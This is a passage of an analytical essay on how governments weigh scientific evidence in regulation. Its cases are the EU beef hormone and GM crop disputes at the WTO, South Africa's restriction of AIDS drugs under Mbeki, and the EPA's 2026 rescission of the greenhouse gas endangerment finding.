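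The EU's refusal to accept any added cancer risk from beef was a threshold choice, and the Appellate Body treated it as one. The EU's claim about the facts was weaker. The EU also applied its caution unevenly by letting pig farmers use carbadox, a growth-promoting drug that raised cancer concerns of its own. The Appellate Body called this difference unjustifiable, though it did not find that the hormone ban was disguised protectionism. The ban therefore fails the part of the override test that requires equal standards. The case still differed greatly from that of Soviet genetics, because the EU itself submitted the reports that contradicted its position.

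### Sanctions and the 2008 ruling

The European Commission welcomed the 1998 decision. CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones* reported that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three main findings and confirmed the EU's right to choose a high level of protection. But the ban stayed in place, and in July 1999 the WTO authorised retaliation. The United States put 100% duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, according to the US trade representative's office, and Canada imposed smaller sanctions.

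The EU meanwhile paid for more research. In 2003 it adopted a directive making the ban on oestradiol permanent, because its scientists now considered it a carcinogen. They found the evidence on the other five hormones insufficient, so the EU made those bans provisional under Article 5.7. It then argued that it had complied and that the American duties should end. USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* records the EU's complaint of November 2004.

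That complaint led to the Appellate Body's fullest statement, in October 2008, on how far a panel may judge the science itself. The panel had surveyed its experts and sided with the majority, or with whichever opinion it found best argued. The Appellate Body ruled that a panel may not decide whether a risk assessment is correct. It should check four things:

1. which scientific work the government relied on;
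2. whether that work comes from a qualified and respected source and meets the standards of its field, even if most scientists disagree with it;
3. whether the reasoning is coherent and the evidence supports the conclusions;
4. whether the results are enough to justify the restriction.

This is close to the "hard look" that US courts take at agencies. The Appellate Body also found that two of the panel's experts should not have served, because they had helped to write the JECFA evaluations that the EU was disputing. It also made Article 5.7 easier to use by finding that new studies can make the evidence insufficient again if they cast real doubt on the earlier conclusions, even without overturning them.

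The Appellate Body could not decide whether the new bans were lawful, so the duties stayed and the two sides negotiated. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2010) describes a May 2009 settlement in which the EU gave more access to hormone-free beef. The United States ended the higher duties two years later. Canada settled in 2017 as part of a wider trade deal. Euromeat News' *EU and Canada ended hormone-treated meat dispute after 21 years* gives Canada's duty-free quota as 50,000 tons of hormone-free beef.

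These deals ended the trade dispute without settling whether the meat is dangerous. The "provisional" bans on five hormones have lasted more than twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to review them within a reasonable time.

### The moratorium on modified crops

The United States, Canada and Argentina brought the second dispute in May 2003. The EU had a procedure for approving genetically modified crops, but it approved none between October 1998 and 2004. No official body had adopted a moratorium, but the panel found that five member states, the Commission or both had blocked approvals through action or inaction, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision to approve no more crops until the EU had agreed on stricter rules.

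In 2006 the panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision, not a health restriction, so the EU did not need a risk assessment for it. The moratorium broke only the EU's duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* reports that the panel found such delay for 24 of 27 products. *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech* (2006) points out that the EU had to finish these procedures but did not have to approve anything. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops are safe.

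Separately, six member states had used a safeguard clause to impose nine national bans on crops that already had approval. One was a Greek import ban on Topas 19/2, a type of oilseed rape. The EU's own scientific committees had reported favourably on these crops and did not change their view after reviewing the six governments' reasons for the bans.

The panel reasoned that the evidence could not be insufficient if the committees had been able to assess the risks. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the governments therefore could not use Article 5.7 and needed a proper risk assessment. None had one that supported its ban. All nine bans therefore breached Articles 5.1 and 2.2, according to the WTO (2006).

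### Arguments for and against waiting

Europeans had good reason to distrust official reassurance. For years British ministers had said that beef was safe despite BSE, or mad cow disease, and in March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Governments considering modified crops soon afterwards could not expect "no evidence of harm" to satisfy voters. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the EU defended its right at the WTO to allow modified organisms onto the market only after a careful assessment of the risks.

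Critics of the crops feared allergies, antibiotic resistance and the spread of modified genes to other plants, and thought some effects might take decades to appear. A feeding trial lasting a few months could not rule out such delayed effects. But the same is true of any new food, so this argument could be used to delay any of them indefinitely. The delay also harmed some people outside Europe. The United States told the panel that the moratorium had helped lead some developing countries to restrict modified crops and hold back research on them.

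Vecchione's *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* criticises the WTO for leaving no real room for precaution, because a government must prove that the evidence is insufficient before it can use Article 5.7. The crops ruling partly supports this criticism. A committee can complete an assessment and still leave important questions open, but the panel treated a completed assessment as enough to rule out Article 5.7. The 2008 hormones ruling reduced this problem but did not remove it.

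The moratorium was mostly a threshold choice. Ministers could want tracing and labelling rules before approving more crops without believing that any particular crop was dangerous. They were at fault for never adopting the policy openly, which meant nobody could hold them to a reason or an end date. The national bans fail the override test. The six governments said that particular crops might be dangerous, and they kept the bans even though the committees responsible for checking that claim did not accept it.

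The EU did not appeal. It had already begun approving modified crops again, and it later settled with Canada and Argentina. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008, but the request went to arbitration, and USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still lists the case as pending. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that member states could refuse to grow an approved crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without having to claim that it was dangerous.

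### Gene-edited plants, 2018–2026

Tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made by new methods of this kind. The law exempted older methods, which use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because they had a long safety record. A plant with one chosen change therefore needed full authorisation, even though plants with many random changes were exempt.

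The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law was unfit for such plants and proposed a new one in 2023. Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201 according to *EU Adopts NGT Law* (Royère-Koonings, 2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the size and number of genetic changes. The EU will treat these like ordinary plants once an authority has verified their status. All other plants covered by the regulation go into category 2 and stay under the existing rules. Plants carrying genes from species they could not cross with also stay under those rules. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission (2026)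 notes that it will not apply until 17 July 2028.

Detlef Weigel, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute, told Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) that there is no convincing scientific reason to treat an edited plant like a classic transgenic one if it has no foreign DNA and its changes could also arise by natural mutation. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations complained to Ingredients Network that the Commission was "watering down" the risk assessment. The criticism has some merit because the criteria mostly count and measure changes to DNA, and a single small change can sometimes matter more than twenty others, but that is equally true of conventional breeding. Stricter rules would also be hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA.

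The legislators kept plants edited to tolerate herbicides out of category 1 because, they said, such crops can encourage resistant weeds and heavier spraying. They acknowledge that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", and they also cite the EU's target for cutting pesticide use. This is a threshold choice, since they gave their reasons openly and did not claim that editing makes the weeds worse. But an edited plant needs an authorisation that a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance does not.

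## AIDS drugs in South Africa, 1999–2003

South Africa's government restricted AIDS medicines that its own drug regulator had approved. In the same years, several European governments banned genetically modified crops that the EU's own scientific committees had cleared, but the delay in South Africa did far more harm. In October 1999 Thabo Mbeki, who had become president that June, questioned the safety of AZT, the oldest drug against the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV). A few months later he questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. About 4 million South Africans had the virus by then.

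### What scientists knew in 1999

The dispute was over whether HIV causes AIDS and whether AZT and a newer drug, nevirapine, do more good than harm. A person can accept that HIV causes AIDS and still doubt the drugs, because a drug may attack the right virus and still poison the patient. Accepting the drugs' benefits while denying that HIV causes AIDS is hard to defend, since both drugs work by blocking an enzyme that HIV uses to copy itself.

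Nearly all specialists had accepted the first claim since the 1980s. The best-known exception was Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley virologist who had done respected work on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. He later argued to a panel set up by Mbeki that retroviruses do not kill the cells they enter, that antibodies to HIV ought to protect people, and that a fast-multiplying virus should not take ten years to cause disease (Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel, 2001).

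Nobody in 2000 could fully explain how HIV destroys immune cells, so it was fair to ask. But doctors can show that something causes a disease before they know how, as they did with smoking and lung cancer. Men with severe haemophilia provided unusually clear evidence because some caught HIV from clotting factor made from donated blood and others did not. In Britain, about 8 in 1,000 of these men died each year between 1977 and 1984. Sarah Darby and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1995 that after 1984 the rate stayed at 8 among the uninfected men but reached 81 among the infected. Poverty and malnutrition, which dissenters often blamed for AIDS in Africa, cannot explain that difference.

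The dissenters were right that AZT is toxic. Taken for months, it can damage bone marrow and cause severe anaemia, as researchers reported in 1987 alongside the first trial that showed a benefit. Long courses of nevirapine can cause dangerous rashes and liver damage. But a short course to protect a baby at birth requires far less of either drug.

### The Kampala trial

An intensive course of AZT during pregnancy and birth had already cut transmission of HIV from mother to child by two-thirds, but it was too expensive and complicated for most African hospitals. HIVNET 012, a trial at Mulago Hospital in Kampala, Uganda, compared two simpler treatments. Mothers in the nevirapine group took one tablet when labour began, and their babies had one dose of syrup within three days. Mothers in the AZT group took tablets every three hours during labour, and their babies had syrup twice a day for a week.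 Between November 1997 and April 1999 the researchers randomly assigned 313 women to each group. Nearly all the babies were breastfed, which can also pass on the virus.

The first results appeared in September 1999, the month before Mbeki questioned AZT. Jackson, Guay and colleagues (2003) later reported the share of babies with HIV up to the age of 18 months.

| Age | AZT group | Nevirapine group |
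|---|---|---|
| 1–3 days | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| 6–8 weeks | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| 14–16 weeks | 22.1% | 13.5% |
| 18 months | 25.8% | 15.7% |

By 18 months, nevirapine had prevented about 10 infections per 100 babies compared with AZT, a relative reduction of 41% (95% confidence interval 16 to 59). The gap was small at first, partly because an infection during labour takes a while to show up in a blood test. In the AZT group 41 babies had died by 18 months, compared with 32 in the nevirapine group. Serious side effects were few in both groups.

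HIVNET 012 had weaknesses. The researchers dropped its placebo group in 1998, after a trial in Thailand showed that a short course of AZT worked, so the trial cannot show how much better nevirapine is than no treatment. Mothers and staff also knew who was taking which drug, though the people who confirmed each baby's infection did not. According to the campaign site AIDSTruth, the trial came under review because nevirapine's manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, wanted to use it to support a US application. In 2005 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, criticised some of the record-keeping but found the results sound.

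### From a speech to a panel

On 28 October 1999, President Mbeki told the upper house of parliament that lawsuits against AZT were pending in three countries and that "a large volume of scientific literature" alleged the drug was a danger to health (Mbeki 1999, *Address of President Mbeki, at the National Council of Provinces*). He asked the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, to find out where the truth lay, and urged members to read the literature on the Internet.

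A president who hears that a drug may be poisonous is right to ask whether it is. Earlier in the same speech, Mbeki had sensibly criticised the police for publishing an estimate that victims reported only one rape in 36, when nobody in the force could say where the number came from. He was much less demanding about the literature on AZT. Anthony Brink, a lawyer, says the manuscript of his book *Debating AZT* moved Mbeki to investigate. On Politicsweb, Brink quotes a chemical supplier's label warning that AZT harms the blood and bone marrow. Such a label is meant for people handling the pure substance, and a doctor cannot use it to judge whether a measured dose will help a patient more than it harms her.

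The Medicines Control Council, South Africa's drug regulator, had already approved AZT, as the manufacturer pointed out in the Mail & Guardian. The newspaper later criticised Tshabalala-Msimang for rejecting two of the council's reports on antiretrovirals, the class of drugs that includes AZT and nevirapine. Its comment called Mbeki's sources "dubious schools of research".

According to the magazine POZ, in January 2000 Mbeki phoned and faxed questions to David Rasnick, a Californian biochemist who denied that HIV causes AIDS. The next month an adviser to the health ministry announced plans for an international panel. Journaids' *2000* quotes Mbeki's spokesman, Parks Mankahlana, as saying the panel would look into "everything about AIDS", including whether HIV existed.

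### How the panel misstated the balance of evidence

KFF Health News' *Mbeki's Advisory Panel to Release Findings on AIDS in Early 2001* counted 33 scientists from 14 countries on the panel. They included Luc Montagnier, whose laboratory first isolated HIV, and the South African epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim. The panel also included Duesberg, Rasnick and about ten others who doubted or denied that HIV causes AIDS. It met in May and July 2000 and soon split into two camps. Rasnick argued that AIDS would disappear at once if governments outlawed HIV testing and stopped the use of AIDS drugs.

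Few of the scientists who accepted HIV as the cause of AIDS joined the Internet discussion between the meetings, and the health minister complained about their absence. They may have seen little point in arguing over a settled question, but as a result dissenters wrote much of the discussion. Malegapuru Makgoba, who accepted HIV as the cause and headed the country's Medical Research Council, brought South African data to the second meeting. The data showed that far more young adults had died in 1999 than in 1990, a pattern described in the council's own history. The national statistics agency challenged the council's reading of the figures.

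The panel's report, dated March 2001, gives separate recommendations from each camp and "explicitly avoids passing judgement" on whose arguments are valid. One of its ten research proposals is a study of whether HIV or the drugs against it do more harm. Abdool Karim told Cherry that the panellists had no control over how the report was compiled (*Report fudges issue as South Africa fights on against HIV*, 2001).

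In its conclusion, the Presidential Advisory Panel on AIDS defended its choice of members by arguing that a panel of people who shared one belief would give biased advice. Balance is a reasonable aim where experts are divided, and US law also calls for it on government advisory committees. But a government can use a panel either to hear the arguments or to learn what most experts think. Two or three able dissenters are enough to present the arguments, while learning what most experts think requires a panel whose proportions reflect the field. If one specialist in a hundred rejected HIV as the cause, which is probably an overestimate, a panel of 33 chosen at random would have a 72% chance of containing no dissenters. A minister who saw about a dozen dissenters on such a panel could easily think the field was deeply split.

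The report made this worse by not weighing the arguments. According to its own conclusion, the format did not allow the detailed scientific argument needed to resolve the differences. Mazur's mediator, who would have listed the points in dispute without judging them, might have produced much the same document.

On 6 July 2000, two days after the second meeting, *Nature* published the Durban Declaration, signed by more than 5,000 scientists and doctors. It called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous. The signatures showed expert opinion much better than the panel had, although they did not prove the claim. Mankahlana said that if the drafters sent the declaration to the president, it would end up in a dustbin. A week later Nelson Mandela, Mbeki's predecessor, said the poor would want leaders to put the dispute "on the backburner" (quoted in Gumede) and help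 people who were dying.

### Nevirapine at two sites per province

In July 2000 Boehringer Ingelheim offered South Africa free nevirapine for five years to protect newborns from HIV. The next month the government decided to supply it at only two research sites in each of the nine provinces. These sites, the first of which opened in May 2001, would serve about 10% of births in public hospitals. Doctors in private practice could prescribe the drug to anyone who needed it. The government estimated that about 70,000 children a year were catching HIV from their mothers.

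The Treatment Action Campaign, a group that pushed for access to AIDS drugs, sued the government in August 2001 and won in the High Court in December. In April 2002 the Constitutional Court refused to let the government suspend a related order to supply nevirapine during its appeal (Blaine 2002, *Nevirapine*).

The government gave four reasons for the restriction, and the Constitutional Court of South Africa answered each in *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (No 2)* (2002).

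| The government's concern | The judges' answer |
|---|---|
| Breastfeeding would undo the benefit | Only some babies catch HIV this way, so the drug still saves lives |
| The virus might become resistant | Resistance would probably fade, and infection was a much greater danger to the baby |
| The drug might be unsafe | The evidence of harm came from long-term use, not from one dose at birth |
| Hospitals lacked counsellors and money | Many hospitals and clinics outside the sites already offered testing and counselling |

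### What the Constitutional Court decided

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care and requires the state to take "reasonable" measures, within its available resources, to provide it. On 5 July 2002 the judges ruled unanimously that the restriction was unreasonable.

The judges did not have to rule on the cause of AIDS, because the government never asked them to. In its own treatment protocol, the government accepted that antiretrovirals reduce transmission from mother to child. Senior civil servants gave the main evidence, and neither the health minister nor her provincial counterparts submitted an affidavit. Nobody therefore had to defend the dissenters' theories under oath.

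The judges also did not have to choose between rival scientists on safety. By law, the Medicines Control Council could register a drug only after finding it safe, effective and of good quality. The council had registered nevirapine in 1998 and approved its use at birth in April 2001. The government was also giving the drug to thousands of women at its research sites, and the judges thought it "unthinkable" that the government would gamble with their lives. In the benzene case, US judges had asked whether a regulator had enough evidence to act, whereas South African ministers were refusing to act on a finding their regulator had already made.

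The Constitutional Court of South Africa held that courts are poorly equipped to decide how best to spend public money, and it declined to order free formula milk because the evidence was too uncertain where families lacked clean water. But it ordered the government to allow nevirapine wherever a doctor thought it appropriate and the hospital could test and counsel the mother, and to take reasonable steps to extend those services. The government could switch to another method if it was at least as good. Money was less of an obstacle by then, because the AIDS budget had risen from 350 million rand to 1 billion in a year.

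In April 2002, while the appeal was pending, the cabinet announced that its policy was based on the premise that HIV causes AIDS. It approved a national plan for treating adults and children in November 2003, and public clinics began to offer treatment the next year.

### Estimating the lives lost

In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) calculated the lives lost each year by multiplying the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who could have had treatment and the share who did. They thought the country could have treated 50% of those in need in 2005, when it treated 23%. Multiplying that gap of 27 percentage points by the year's 320,000 deaths gives 86,400 lives lost. Their total for 2000–2005 is about 334,000 lives. These people lost an estimated average of 6.7 years of life, or 2.2 million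 years altogether.

They did a similar calculation for babies. They started with 60,000 infections a year, assumed that nevirapine could have reached 55% of mothers by 2005, and used the 47% reduction in transmission from the early HIVNET 012 results. They estimated that about 35,000 infections could have been avoided, and that these infections led to 1.6 million lost years of life.

The estimate of deaths depends most on the assumption about how quickly treatment could have spread. If coverage could have reached only 40% in 2005, instead of 50%, the estimate falls from 334,000 to about 227,000, and at 70% it rises to about 503,000. The researchers considered 50% cautious because Botswana had reached 85% and Namibia 71%, but Botswana had fewer than 2 million people, while South Africa had about 5.5 million with HIV. More than half of the 334,000 deaths fall in 2004 and 2005, after the cabinet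 had approved treatment. Some of those resulted from the slow start, but others may reflect staff shortages that any government would have faced. The figure for babies has a different problem, because the 47% compares nevirapine with AZT, not with no drug.

The economist Nicoli Nattrass had already estimated that 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections could have been avoided between 1999 and 2007. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* explains that she used a demographic model to estimate what would have happened if the whole country had provided the drugs at the rate of the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy. The Western Cape was also unusually well prepared. Surveys submitted to the court showed that all its fixed clinics offered HIV tests, compared with 40% in KwaZulu-Natal and 15% in Northern Province. Her total is close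 to Chigwedere and colleagues' total, but the two cover different years, and both depend on how fast less prepared clinics could have matched better prepared ones.

A later model supports an estimate of this general scale. *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* (2017) reports that treatment prevented an estimated 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that a swift programme with high uptake could have prevented 2.20 million. The difference of 480,000 includes deaths in years after Mbeki left office in 2008, so he cannot be responsible for all of it. Even so, it is hard to find plausible assumptions under which the delay caused only a few thousand deaths.

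### Which grounds for caution were good ones

Cost was a serious reason to hesitate over lifelong treatment. *HAART* (2005), an article on the combination therapy of that name, still called it an expensive option that many low-income countries could not afford. If Mbeki had said that the drugs worked but the country needed the money for housing and clean water, he would have been openly setting an action threshold. But cost does not explain why the government restricted a drug it was getting for free, or why, according to Chigwedere and colleagues, it obstructed a $72 million grant that the Global Fund, an international health charity, had awarded to KwaZulu-Natal in 2002.

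Distrust of drug companies also had a basis. Mason (2000), in *South Africa* on the World Socialist Web Site, describes how the industry went to court over the government's 1997 attempt to obtain cheaper medicines. The companies dropped the case only in April 2001. Boehringer Ingelheim had donated the nevirapine syrup for the Kampala trial, and one of its employees helped with the dosing. This was a good reason to want public funding and an independent regulator. In this case, the US National Institutes of Health had sponsored the trial, and South Africa's own regulator had approved the drug.

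Anti-colonial suspicion also came from experience. In 1998 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes under apartheid, heard testimony about research on a vaccine to make black people infertile. In a lecture in October 2001, Mbeki complained that others saw Africans as promiscuous carriers of germs. This history gave him good reason to reject insulting explanations and to want evidence from Africa. But HIVNET 012 was evidence from Africa, and some of his strongest critics were black South African scientists such as Makgoba.

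Mbeki's question about why HIV spread mainly between men and women in Africa was also reasonable. Researchers in Cape Town had already found that gay men there mostly carried one subtype of the virus and heterosexuals another, which suggests two separate epidemics.

The best grounds for caution were the practical ones his officials gave in court. Bottle-feeding is dangerous without clean water, and counselling takes trained staff. These problems justified careful pilot sites for the full programme, but they did not justify withholding nevirapine from hospitals that could already use it safely. Drug resistance turned out to be more important than the judges expected. In Botswana, Shahin Lockman and colleagues reported in 2007 that treatment based on nevirapine failed much more often in women who had taken the single dose and started treatment within six months of giving birth. Women who started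 later did about as well as those who had taken a placebo. The sensible course, which the court's order allowed, was to hand out nevirapine at once and replace it when hospitals could manage a stronger combination.

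## The US finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, 2009–2026

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. In February 2026 it rescinded that finding and repealed every federal limit on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. Here the regulator itself withdrew the finding, whereas in South Africa ministers refused to act on their drug regulator's finding. The EPA had proposed the change partly on scientific grounds, but in the final rule it dropped those grounds and argued that Congress had never given it the power to set such limits.

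Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgement, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". That judgement is called an endangerment finding. The finding itself sets no limits, but it obliges the EPA to set them. Congress adopted the quoted wording after the dispute over lead in petrol.

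### The 2007 ruling and the 2009 finding

In 1999 a coalition of 19 environmental groups asked the EPA to limit four greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency refused in 2003, saying that greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants" under the Act. It added that regulating them would be bad policy anyway, because it would interfere with fuel-economy rules and with President George W. Bush's preference for voluntary measures. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court rejected both reasons by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, who had also written the leading opinion in the benzene case, held that the Act's definition of an air pollutant covers "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe".

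The Court's rejection of the policy argument was just as important. The duty to regulate depends on a judgement about danger, so the EPA could not refuse to make that judgement merely because it disliked the consequences. It could find that the gases endanger people, find that they do not, or explain why the science was too uncertain to tell. The justices did not decide which was right, but they required the agency to base its reasons on the statute. An administrator therefore could not base the finding on a belief that regulation was pointless or too expensive.

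The EPA answered in December 2009 with a two-part finding, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff summarises in *EPA Eliminates Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. The first part was that six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endanger health and welfare, and the second was that new vehicles contribute to them. For the first part, the agency relied on large reviews of the research, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. It cited projections that the world would warm by 1.8 to 4.0 °C between 1990 and 2100, and linked warming to heat deaths, dirtier air, extreme weather, rising seas and crop damage.

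For the second part, it calculated that US vehicles produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The agency conceded that it would usually want a larger share before blaming a source for local smog. But it reasoned that every source of a global problem is small, and that all of them must "do their part" to avoid a tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource each do a little damage and together ruin it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012.

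### Five scientists and a draft

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered the EPA to advise on whether the finding was lawful and should still apply. Lee Zeldin, the new administrator, recommended a month later that the agency reconsider it, and he signed a proposal to rescind it on 29 July. Most of the proposal was about law, but it also proposed that, if the legal arguments failed, Zeldin would find that the science did not support the original finding, on the grounds that the projections behind it had been too pessimistic.

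The proposal cited a report from the Department of Energy. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had picked five well-known critics of mainstream climate science to write it: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The five, called the Climate Working Group, accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that many models exaggerate the warming, that the extra gas helps plants grow, that the economic damage will be smaller than most people believe, and that US policy can have only an undetectable direct effect on the global climate.

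Some of this is ordinary scientific debate. Many other climate scientists think that some models run too hot and that the highest emissions scenarios are implausible. However, more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, sent in a long review accusing the group of citing studies selectively and misrepresenting others. In September 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in their own assessment that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

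Wright disbanded the group that month, after environmental organisations had sued. In January 2026 a federal judge found that he had convened it unlawfully, as noted in *The EPA Doubles Down on Science Denial to Undo Climate Protections* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the groups now challenging the rescission. The law at issue requires the government's advisory committees to have balanced membership and work in public. The ruling concerned how Wright had set up the group, not whether its report was right.

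The draft does badly on the first two questions of the test for an override. Trump had called climate change a hoax for years before anyone reviewed the evidence, and the EPA gave a report by a working group of five hand-picked critics more prominence than it gave any comparable group on the other side. The draft does better on the third question. The agency took about 572,000 written comments, with climate science the most common subject, and then dropped both the scientific argument and the report. It mentioned "concerns raised by some commenters" in a footnote to the final rule. The EPA told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the working group (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*).

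### "Gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025, four days before the group completed a draft of its report, Trump issued an executive order setting a standard for such work. The order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, lists nine qualities that federal science should have. Among other things, it should be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, falsifiable, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review.

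The list is incomplete as an evidence standard because it does not tell an official how much evidence is enough, though hardly any scientist would object to its aims. It also leaves room for selective enforcement, because "reproducible" has more than one meaning. Climate science and benzene research can both pass if it means that someone else can reanalyse the data. Neither can pass if it means repeating the events, since nobody can rerun the twentieth century without coal or expose another group of Ohio factory workers to benzene to see whether they get leukaemia.

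The order also affects the action threshold. It tells agencies not to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent, and it criticises the use of one climate scenario that assumes an enormous increase in coal burning. That criticism is fair, since agencies had sometimes presented the scenario as a likely future. But an unlikely outcome can still account for most of the expected harm if it is bad enough, which is why engineers study reactor accidents. A president may decide that the government should give such outcomes less weight, but this order presents that decision as a rule about scientific quality, where readers are less likely to notice it.

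Each agency head assigns a political appointee to handle alleged violations, so the person who decides whether a study is good enough may belong to an administration that wants a particular answer. The working group's report would have been a good first case, because the energy department published it without independent peer review, one of the nine qualities, and the EPA still cited it.

### What the final rule decides

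In the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency gives three main grounds and says that each would be enough without the others:

1. The best reading of the statute does not cover climate change. "Air pollution" means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The EPA also may not make a finding without setting limits at the same time, or judge the danger from the world's emissions separately from the contribution of US vehicles.
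2. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance, and Congress never gave it here.
3. Limits on vehicles would be futile, because even eliminating their emissions would barely affect global temperature or sea level.

The agency treats the third ground, futility, both as a sign that Congress cannot have meant the law to cover climate change and as a separate reason to repeal the limits even if the 2009 finding was lawful.

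The rule contains no new finding on whether greenhouse gases are dangerous. The EPA writes that it has no authority to settle the scientific questions under this section of the Act, and it describes the National Academies' work on climate science as "not pertinent" to its decision. Still, Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis, and the agency warns readers not to take the rule as an endorsement of it. In the summary, the agency also asserts that rising greenhouse gas levels have done less harm in the United States than it anticipated in 2009. It offers no support for this there, and it says elsewhere that it cannot resolve questions of this kind.

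Trump spoke less carefully at the White House event announcing the repeal, where he said that the 2009 finding "had no basis in fact", according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. Anyone who heard only the president would think the government had found climate change harmless, but the rule makes no such finding.

If the legal reading is correct, the rescission does not override the evidence, because Congress is free to leave a real danger unregulated. But Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) argues that the rule still depends on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* makes a similar complaint. These critics are right about the third ground, which depends entirely on a calculation.

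### Working through the futility calculation

The EPA started from a mid-range projection of world emissions. It used a simplified climate model to estimate how much future warming would come from the exhaust of all US road vehicles, new and old, and a second model to estimate their contribution to sea level rise. It then halved the results, because emissions limits apply only to new vehicles, and the strictest limits, set in 2024, would have cut those vehicles' emissions by roughly half.

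| Change after 2027 | World total | From all US road vehicles | With the 50% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature by 2050 | 0.53 °C | 0.013 °C | 0.007 °C |
| Temperature by 2100 | 1.28 °C | 0.037 °C | 0.019 °C |
| Sea level by 2050 | 12.4 cm | 0.09 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Sea level by 2100 | 69.5 cm | 1.4 cm | 0.7 cm |

By 2100, US vehicles would account for 2.9% of the further warming, and limits might prevent 1.5%. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a guest writer on a blog critical of mainstream climate science could think of no argument that 0.007 °C or 0.7 cm was more than trivial, but he had paired the temperature figure for 2050 with the sea-level figure for 2100. The EPA is also careless with its figures. In one passage it says that eliminating all vehicle emissions would change the temperature by 0.013 °C by 2100, which is about a third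 of its own estimate. It also describes the discounted effect on sea level as much less than 1% of the total, though its figures for 2100 give 1%.

The effect is still small when these slips are corrected, and modelling that commenters sent in gave similar results. An agency that distrusts climate models can use them here without contradicting itself, because if the models exaggerate warming, as the administration suspects, the limits would achieve even less.

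The weak step in the EPA's argument is the inference that a small effect is immaterial. The EPA points out that measured global temperature varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the 0.037 °C that vehicles would add by 2100. That comparison helps to show whether the effect could be detected in the temperature record, but it doesn't measure harm, because year-to-year variations largely cancel out, while the extra warming would be present in hot and cool years alike. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the warming after 2027 kills a million people and that deaths rise in proportion to temperature, US vehicles would cause about 29,000 of the deaths, and limits might prevent 15,000, though nobody could identify the individuals.

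If US road vehicles account for 0.037 °C out of 1.28 °C, about 35 sources of that size would account for all of it. An agency that judged each source alone could dismiss every one as trivial and still end up with the full 1.28 °C. This could soon matter because the administration has signalled that it will take the same approach to greenhouse gases across the economy, according to the law firm Jackson Walker in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*.

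The EPA replies that limits on ordinary pollutants such as soot help Americans whatever other countries do, while the benefits of climate limits depend on everyone else joining in. This is only half right. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions prevents roughly the same small amount of warming whether or not China cuts its own emissions, though solving the whole problem does depend on other countries. The better distinction is that Americans receive most of the benefit from cleaner air at home but only a small part of the benefit from slower global warming.

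There is legal precedent for ignoring very small effects. The EPA cites a case about air pollution that drifts across state borders, in which the Supreme Court approved a plan that required nothing more of states contributing less than 1% to another state's problem. Its other examples are further from the subject, including one about a survey in which a trademark confused 2% of consumers. But the vehicles' full contribution is nearer to 3%, and the agency gets close to 1% only by halving it.

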